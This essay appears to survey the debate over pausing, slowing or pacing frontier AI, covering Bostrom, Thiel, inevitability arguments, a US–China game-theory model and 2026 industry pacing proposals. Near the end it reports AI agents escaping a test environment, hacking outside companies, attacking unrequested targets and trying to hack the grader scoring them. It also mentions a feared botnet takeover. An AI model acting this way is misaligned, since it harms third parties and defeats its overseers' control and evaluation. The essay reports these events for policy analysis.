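### Objections to counting only the living

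The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that most people would not accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the offer crazy. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a serious omission, but a pause also raises a problem of consent, since many dying patients would not agree to wait.

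A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a related objection online, arguing that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of its own immortality. Bostrom replied that the interests of living people are only one part of ethics, but a part worth analysing separately. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

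The reader has the stronger argument. Parents who spend more on this year's holiday than on the twenty-third century may still be horrified at the thought that nobody will be alive then. But Bostrom's defenders are right that people's behaviour shows little concern for the far future. One defender cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

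How much risk is acceptable also depends on who is judging it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The founder of an AI company could therefore take a risk that is reasonable from a selfish point of view but would be wrong for someone who also cares about future generations.

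Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. One reader predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed a summary of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the words "so we should go for it", although he wrote underneath that a pause might make sense near the end.

### The fear of stagnation

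According to the stagnation thesis, technological progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970, and the visible improvement in computers has hidden the slowdown. If that is right, a pause in AI would matter more than it would if other technologies were improving quickly.

In his 2011 *National Review* essay *The End of the Future*, Thiel began with transport. Travel had become faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways, cars and jets, but it slowed when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. He thought the high price of fuel pointed to a larger failure in energy. Oil cost more in real terms than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power had never become "too cheap to meter", as its supporters had promised in 1954. American energy use per person, which had risen for most of the industrial era, stopped rising in the 1970s.

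Scientific progress is hard to add up across all fields, so Thiel used incomes as a substitute measure, according to Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*. He argued that if science and technology were advancing quickly, people should be getting richer, but incomes had been flat. He acknowledged that other factors could offset the gains.

The economist Robert Gordon made the fullest case that American growth has slowed in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). By his figures, American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. deBoer's *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026) restates the argument. He writes that a person moved from 1926 to 1976 would hardly recognise the world, while one moved from 1976 to 2026 would soon feel at home. In 1900 about 100 of every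 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 about 20 did, and now a little under 6 do.

Infant mortality is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rate that has fallen from 100 to 20 can't fall by another 80. deBoer replies that reaching the limits of progress proves his point. Reaching them does show that the largest gains are over, but not that people have become worse at inventing things.

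Critics also object to the choice of examples. Tupy and Pooley, in *Peter Thiel's Pessimism Is (Largely) Mistaken*, prefer "time prices", the hours of work needed to buy something, and find that 50 basic commodities have become far more abundant by this measure. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that small advances often combine into large ones, and that apparent lulls such as America's Gilded Age have come before periods of upheaval. These are reasonable points against the claim that progress has stopped, but weaker ones against the claim that it has slowed, since goods can keep getting cheaper at half the former rate.

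The slowdown in American productivity is real, but it is a reason to fear halting AI only if AI would end the slowdown, and believers in stagnation disagree about that. deBoer thinks it won't. He argues that AI produces text, images and code, which were already plentiful, while people need housing, cheaper energy and better cancer treatments. Growth stayed at around 2% through the first years of chatbots. His argument is weakest on research, because a cancer drug begins as information about which molecule to make.

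*EA as Antichrist*, an essay on a forum for people who try to do as much good as possible, reconstructs Thiel's argument about AI. Its premises are that stagnation leads to conflict, which Andreessen also believes, that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, and that AI is unlikely to be transformative enough to pose a very large threat. It concludes that societies should accept more risk in return for growth.

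The last two premises are consistent only if AI is powerful enough to revive the economy but too weak to threaten anyone's survival. Many economists hold something like this view. But if AI matters about as much as the internet did, losing it for a few years would be disappointing but hardly catastrophic. Rich countries have also lived through half a century of the slower growth that Thiel describes without going to war with each other. Their politics may have become angrier, but if Thiel's thesis is right, people can probably survive a long period of stagnation.

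The cause of the slowdown also matters. Gordon thinks the great inventions were one-time gains, because a country can only get electricity and indoor plumbing once. In his view, a halt to AI would leave growth slow but would not have caused the slowdown. Thiel blames culture and politics. He dates the defeat of progress to the summer of 1969, when men reached the moon and, three weeks later, hippies gathered at Woodstock. For Thiel, a ban on AI would repeat the mistake in the one field that had escaped it.

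### Pauses that do not end

Bostrom's paper also lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. For example, a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always wants one more minute. The extensions could continue even if no one in government were as irrational as the swimmer. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting will always suit them, and by the time they are old, others will have replaced them.

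In Bostrom's simplest model, a permanent ban would be nearly as bad for living people as extinction. Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. An immediate launch gives people an average of 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, and a launch after the pause gives them 0.85 × 1,400 = 1,190, if we ignore deaths in the meantime. But if the pause never ends, they get only the 40 years they have left. A chance of about 6% that the pause becomes permanent is enough to cancel its benefit.

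This calculation gives ordinary human lives very little value compared with lives of 1,400 years. If later generations count, the comparison changes, because they could live under a permanent ban but not after extinction. They could also lift the ban. One reader of Bostrom's paper doubted that a totalitarian government could last very long without superintelligence to help it, and much the same doubt applies to a ban. Nuclear power, for example, remained available to any country that changed its mind.

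Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single power, or an international body with broad discretion, controlled the timing. The danger therefore depends on the kind of pause. If the leading company delays its next model, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban can last longer, particularly if it comes from a political movement that treats superintelligence as shameful. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue development.

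Legislators can reduce this risk by writing an end date into the law, so that a pause lapses unless they vote to renew it. They could still keep the pause going indefinitely by renewing it each time.

A temporary pause can still do harm. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, lifting the ban could release several years of progress at once, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between. This objection is strongest against a pause that stops only the largest training runs, but a pause that also stopped research on chips and algorithms would need much more enforcement.

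### The power to enforce a stop

Thiel most fears whoever would enforce a halt to AI. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes his June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, in which he said that people who talk about existential risks should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", by which he meant a totalitarian world state. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* reports his reasoning from the same interview that when people worry about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or the climate, their default political solution is a world government.

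Thiel developed this into four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, in which the world ruler is the biblical Antichrist. According to World News Group's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, earlier stories about the Antichrist never explained how one man could take over the world. Thiel answers that people will be so afraid of Armageddon that they will hand power to whoever promises "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul.

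According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and by July he had written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. The essays draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a charming humanitarian and pacifist. Thiel's modern version is an administrator who talks about safety and ethics and coordinates regulation around the world. He calls climate activists and AI safety researchers, including Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He thinks the treaties and AI moratoriums they want would create the machinery a tyrant needs, though he does not accuse them of evil intentions.

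Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that nobody can debate a regulation on its merits once its supporters are accused of serving the Antichrist. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, connect the timing of the lectures to investors' worries about an AI bubble. Thiel's motives don't settle whether he is right, and his argument doesn't need the theology. People fleeing a tyrant have usually been able to go to another country, and other countries have sometimes defeated the tyrant in war. A world government would leave no other country to flee to and no outside army to defeat it, so a mistake on that scale could last a very long time.

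Bostrom also warns that a strong system of control set up to enforce a pause could push the future in a more totalitarian direction. He had already considered such a system in a 2019 paper that compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He argued there that if some future technology let any small group destroy civilisation, preventing disaster might take extremely thorough policing and effective global government.

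The best reply is that stopping frontier AI would not, at least at first, require watching the whole population. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre of specialised chips, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could monitor those factories and data centres without reading anybody's email. International inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material for decades, and this has not led to a world government. Even Thiel does not reject all cooperation between countries. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview about the same prophecies, he called for a balanced kind of globalisation.

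This reply gets weaker the longer a halt lasts. If algorithms and chips keep improving, building a dangerous system will take less hardware, perhaps eventually only consumer hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent this by also banning research into better algorithms, but that would mean policing what scientists work on and publish. The tyranny argument is therefore a serious objection to a halt lasting decades, but a poor one to a pause of a year or two that relies on counting chips.

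Continuing to develop AI also carries a risk of tyranny. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes Douthat suggesting to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was investing in, such as the surveillance technology of Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people given these orders have sometimes refused. More capable AI could do much of this work instead.

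## The case that AI cannot be stopped

People who fear a halt to AI assume that somebody could bring one about, but many in the industry doubt it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, state the inevitability claim unusually bluntly in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They liken humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, rather than to a ship's captain who can choose a destination. They believe that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because physics limits what works and economic incentives push people to use it.

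Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a milder version of this argument in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. He held that inventions follow one another much as stages of growth do, and that bans mostly postpone them. But he thought only their general forms were inevitable. In his view, somebody was going to invent the telephone, but people could still choose how telephones looked, who owned them and what rules governed them. Barnett and colleagues leave less room for choice, arguing that competition will also make people build AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

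### Inventions with more than one inventor

Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

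This is good evidence that inventions depend on earlier ones, as Heilbroner also argued, but an invention does not always follow quickly once it becomes possible. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a project to map more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are at least 3,500 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in the Soviet Union in 1927, and American companies had to reinvent it in 1962. Believers in inevitability can fairly point out that it was reinvented, but 35 years is a long delay if inventions are supposed to appear as soon as they become possible. A list of inventions also can't include the useful ones that nobody has thought of.

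Simultaneous invention is also stronger evidence about what one inventor can prevent than about what governments can prevent. Suppose that 20 teams are trying to build something, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one team gives up, the chance only falls to 86%, so its quitting makes almost no difference. But if a law stopped 18 of the teams, the chance would fall to 19%, and the average wait would grow from about one year to about five. Hall could not have kept cheap aluminium from the world by abandoning his work, but France and the United States together might have been able to delay it for some time if they had wanted to.

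### The Aztecs and the wheel

The next argument is about societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and European civilisation had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately but are remarkably alike.

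*Technocalvinism*, by Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, disputes the Mechanize view using examples from the history of technology. The title compares that view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but did not use carts on it. Drago also notes that the Greeks had a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

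These examples refute the claim that every society finds the efficient solution. They are weaker evidence against the claim that efficient solutions win in the end, because the Aztecs did without carts only until the Spanish brought them to Mexico. If isolated societies can go without a useful technology for centuries but lose that freedom on contact with others, then the pressure to adopt it comes from rivals rather than from the technology itself, which is a different theory from the one Barnett and colleagues started with.

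### Technologies without substitutes

Nuclear power is an obvious objection to the inevitability claim, since several countries have restricted or abandoned it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a technology is easy to give up when an alternative works nearly as well at a similar price, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They think nuclear weapons are the proper test because nothing else comes close to their power. Many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The essay also describes Britain's failure to stop other countries from copying its industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

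It admits that human cloning is a real counterexample, but plays it down because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. The final version of the claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when the technology offers a *quick and overwhelming* economic or military advantage.

Drago complains that nobody could prove this claim wrong. If people give up a technology, the claim's supporters can say its advantage wasn't decisive, and they can say the same if people develop one early, as with the Apollo moon landings. This is a fair complaint about how some people use the argument, but they could make the claim testable by defining its terms in advance. For example, they could predict that no major power will go 50 years without a technology that would greatly strengthen its army or economy within ten. Historians could then look for cases where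 a society gave up a technology that useful.

Drago's better objection is that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years while it was still too expensive, and it became cheap partly because manufacturers improved as they produced more equipment. So when Barnett and colleagues call a technology irreplaceable, it may only be that nobody has yet paid to develop a substitute. Drago thinks AI progress also depended heavily on decisions that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He believes such choices brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, different choices could have delayed it.

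It is also unclear which side of the line AI falls on. People can already do most of the work that companies want AI to do, so AI has a substitute. A country that halted AI would still have doctors and programmers, much as a country without nuclear reactors still has other power stations. The essay's argument therefore depends on future AI being so much faster and cheaper than people that they no longer count as a substitute. That may well be true, but it is a forecast about AI that can't be established from history.

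### Why companies would replace workers

Barnett and colleagues support that forecast with an example about cleaning rooms. Better tools help a cleaner, but a person still has to be in each room, so the number of cleaners limits how much gets clean. A robot that works without a person removes that limit, because a manufacturer can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to almost every job and conclude that companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind those that don't.

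Drago thinks tools that help people could compete for longer than this suggests. The individuals who would buy AI to keep their jobs far outnumber the companies trying to eliminate those jobs, so the makers of such tools might get feedback sooner and improve faster. He acknowledges that people who have lost their wages make poor customers, so he wants work on these tools to start while ordinary people still have money to spend.

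I doubt this would hold off full automation for long in work like cleaning, where the customer only cares about the result. It might in teaching or politics, where people often want a person to do the job. But the Mechanize argument also has a gap, because it compares robots that can do the whole job with people who have tools, and so assumes that somebody has already built the robots. It explains why companies would buy such robots, but a law against developing them would take effect before there were any to buy.

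The essay also argues that full automation is desirable. Its case depends on this, since even an inevitable disaster would be worth delaying. Drago quotes an article in which Barnett himself estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett and colleagues expect people to live well on redistributed wealth instead. Whether they would depends on taxes and laws, which the essay's argument for inevitability does not settle.

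### Competition as the cause

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and defends a more careful version of it. In a 2025 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door and nobody has to walk through it. He answered that "military–economic competition" forces people through. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their land and resources to that group.

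Dafoe describes this as selection at several levels. Two people can build whatever they like in a garage, but they need money to spread their invention, so it has to survive economic competition. A society's way of life also has to survive its neighbours' armies, and perhaps the limits of its natural environment. Ideas and personalities have plenty of influence at the lower levels, but selection at the higher levels removes the choices that leave a society weak. He thinks this explains why scholars disagree. Those who study a single invention closely see people arguing and changing their minds, while those who study thousands of years see trends that nobody seems to have chosen.

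Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power around 1600, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, this lasted about 200 years. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and said he would return the following year with more ships. Within about 15 years the old order had fallen and Japan was importing Western industry as fast as it could. The Japanese made a real choice about technology, but they could keep to it only as long as stronger countries left them alone.

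In this version, determinism should hold when a technology gives a large advantage and rivals are both close enough and willing to exploit it. Japan had the sea around it, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out, and a country on the open plains of Asia would have had much less than Japan's 200 years. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which should leave societies freer than they were.

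In Dafoe's theory, competition favours whatever makes a group powerful, whether or not it improves anyone's life. He gives the example of farming, which spread even though it probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. So the theory doesn't support the idea that inevitable progress is good. Selection also only works if somebody adopts the technology. If every country able to build a more capable AI agreed not to, and kept to the agreement, there would be no rival to force the others to build it. Competition makes it very hard for one country to hold out alone, but Dafoe's theory leaves open whether all of them could hold out together.

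However, most competition happens in people's heads. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't discover its flaws in flight, and governments adopt weapons because they imagine losing a war without them. This is usually sensible, but a government will feel the same pressure if the threat it imagines isn't real.

### Eventually, and now

Even if the inevitability claim is true, most of the practical questions remain open. Barnett and colleagues write that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible, and that only forgoing it entirely seems beyond human power. Their argument therefore applies to a permanent halt but hardly to a pause or pacing, since both accept that the technology will come.

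In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, argues that even when an outcome is inevitable, it matters when and how it happens. Keller agrees that how people produce things largely shapes how they live. Growing rice, for instance, requires shared irrigation and leads to different communities from growing wheat. But although water flows down towards the sea, some of it is in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years. Keller writes that the end of the British Empire was probably inevitable too, because Britain was too small to run it for ever. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Those details would have mattered to an Indian family in 1947, even if the empire was bound to end.

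Keller does not want America to stop AI on its own, and takes into account the lives that could be lost through delay. Keller objects to people who speed things up and then call themselves "innocent agents of gravity". Faster progress leaves societies less time to prepare, and anyone who thinks the speed is worth it should say why.

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this undermines the claim of inevitability, since nobody should need to work for something that is bound to happen, but a person can be sure that a cure is coming and still work nights to bring it sooner. The advertisement does imply, though, that the date depends on how many talented people join, and the date may be what matters most to someone deciding where to work or a government deciding what to permit.

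In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the industry's best-known recent statement that AI cannot be stopped, though he later wrote essays in favour of pacing. *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, fundamentally untenable. Amodei argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He thought its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or even once they had learned to control fire.

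Even if AI has been inevitable since people learned to control fire, that does not limit how long it could be delayed. Hundreds of thousands of years have passed since then, and another ten years' delay would be consistent with the claim. Amodei therefore needs a separate argument for his statement about slowing, and he offers one about rivals. He argues that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stop, authoritarian countries will continue.

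The argument about companies resembles the case of the 20 teams. Each company is right that the others would replace it if it stopped, but this would no longer be true under a law that applied to all of them. Amodei accepts this, and wants a common legal framework to manage the race among companies in democracies. His case against a slowdown therefore depends on competition from authoritarian countries, above all China.

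### The history inside a forecast

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about history. Those they call transformationalists think AI will certainly or probably remake society. Sceptics either expect slower growth or doubt that anyone can forecast that far ahead. Both sides have to decide whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict, and whether technology will go on accelerating.

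The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole is exponential. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks each is followed by another that grows faster, a pattern he traces back to the Big Bang. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the whole process is itself an S-curve that will flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the data can fit both views until growth starts to slow.

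Both methods have produced wrong forecasts before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output into a law of accelerating thought, and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

AI has become much more capable since Fisher and Severini wrote, which counts against the sceptics who doubted it could. But a curve of AI progress has the same limit as Heilbroner's fixed order of inventions, because it only shows what to expect if people keep developing AI. Dafoe notes that researchers had some of the main ideas behind modern AI long before computing was cheap enough to use them, and that once it was, somebody was almost sure to find what was missing. If the supply of computing power determines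 when AI advances, whoever controls that supply has some control over the timing.

Fisher and Severini end by warning that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Whether they are right depends on what the competitors stand to gain.

### The race with China as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects a common view of the situation.

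| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

A shared pause is the best outcome because it gives both countries time to make AI safe. If only one country races, it gains a lead, but its hurried system might escape control. If both race, neither gets a secure lead and both take that risk. Pausing alone is the worst outcome for a country, because its rival gets ahead and the danger remains.

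Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so pausing is better when *q* is above 2/3. Two presidents who want the same things can therefore choose differently if they disagree only about what China will do. One who sees a 50% chance that China will pause should race, since racing is worth 2.5 and pausing 2. One who sees an 80% chance should pause, since pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

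Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Both a pause and a race are stable outcomes, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If both sides expect the same outcome, they bring it about, so Fisher and Severini's warning is correct for this game.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. This is always greater than 4*q*, the value of pausing, because *q* can't be more than 1. Each side should therefore race whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would pause would still get more by racing (5) than by pausing (4).

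The difference between 3 and 5 depends mostly on how good it would be to win, and therefore on how dangerous AI is, and has little to do with China. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI and dominate the century will put the value at 5 or more. Yudkowsky expects the AI to kill everybody whoever builds it, so he would put every outcome except a shared pause at zero. Pausing is then better if there is any chance that the rival will join in. People who argue about whether China can be trusted are often disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

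Amodei expects China to race because AI is enormously valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma version, enforcement is indeed what matters. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat immediately, in which case the other side starts racing too and both get 2. Cheating on a partner who pauses is now worth 3.5, the average of 5 and 2, which is less than the 4 from honest pausing. Being cheated on is worth 1 instead of 0. Pausing becomes the better choice once *q* is above 2/3, as in the stag hunt. Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, but it must catch cheats before they gain a lead.

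Another way to change the numbers is Amodei's proposal that democracies deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which could slow those countries down by a few years. Democracies could then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. In the stag hunt, a lead makes pausing alone less harmful, because the rival needs time to catch up. If the value of pausing alone rises from 0 to 1.5, the required *q* falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The proposal is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI almost emerges by itself. If a few governments can hold AI back by years by controlling who gets the equipment, then governments can slow it. Chip controls might also lower *q*, since a country that is being deliberately held back has less reason to believe that its rival wants a fair agreement.

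The two-player model is also a simplification. If five developers would each pause with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, each developer faces a chance of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, that the other four all pause. That is just below the threshold, even though each of the four would probably pause. A pause is therefore easier to arrange while only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI.

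All of this assumes that China is in the same race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputed that in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, and that the story of such a race came largely from Americans. He warned that acting on the story could create that race and prevent cooperation that was still possible.

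Chinese companies certainly compete to build frontier AI, but he disputes that the Chinese *state* sees AI as a winner-take-all contest. If he is right, Beijing may place less value on racing alone than Washington assumes, which would make the situation more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma. Even then, a pause could fail, because a government that isn't racing towards superintelligence may still see no reason to let foreigners inspect its data centres. Its intentions could also change, particularly if it saw America racing.

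Amodei wrote that he could not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop. That implies a *q* close to zero, and if *q* is zero, racing is the better choice in both versions of the game. But *q* depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect America to do, and American essays claiming that nobody will ever stop may influence that expectation.

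## The case for slowing down without stopping

In January 2026, Amodei thought that even slowing AI down substantially was untenable. In September, he asked the whole industry to do it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. They still want AI to become more capable, but they no longer think companies should improve it as fast as possible.

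### What changed in the summer of 2026

Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). But the company expected little from acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Downes (2026) relays the company's argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

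On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

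A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds AI. The letter had 1,324 signatures in early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI for the company Safe Superintelligence.

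The letter's signatories request less than its title suggests. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools they want as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also stresses that they are not calling for a change of pace now. An engineer who thought the current speed was fine could have signed. But more than a thousand people who build frontier AI evidently think governments might be able to slow it, since they asked for the tools.

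Pachocki soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his opinion that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second is the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

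Each reason depends partly on the other. If AI were improving slowly, the break-ins would have been a lesson that did little harm, and people would have had years to learn from it. But the forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own worry, and defenders will also have better AI by then.

He also explains why he saw no use in a pause in 2023. Models then could do little to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have the faults that researchers need to study. Bostrom's advice to hurry to harbour and berth slowly rests on a similar idea. But people who wanted a pause in 2023 could reply that laws, inspections and treaties also take years to prepare, and that this work could have started before any model was dangerous.

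### Three steps and a short lead

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

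According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest global agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects that agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and that agreeing to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

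The comparison leaves out how hard it would be to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same whether its AI is answering customers' questions or designing a better AI. It would be easier to confirm that a data centre has shut down than that it is working on the permitted tasks at the permitted speed. In this respect, a global halt might be simpler to enforce than global pacing, though countries would be less willing to agree to it.

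Amodei thinks that without an agreement with China, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Yet in his September essay he hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The lead is too short to provide all of that time, so the rest would have to come from a deal with China or from measures that slow China down, such as chip controls.

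### Five principles and a 14-day wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit the models.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with employee-like access.
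4. A speed limit prevents *full* recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law paces the frontier itself.

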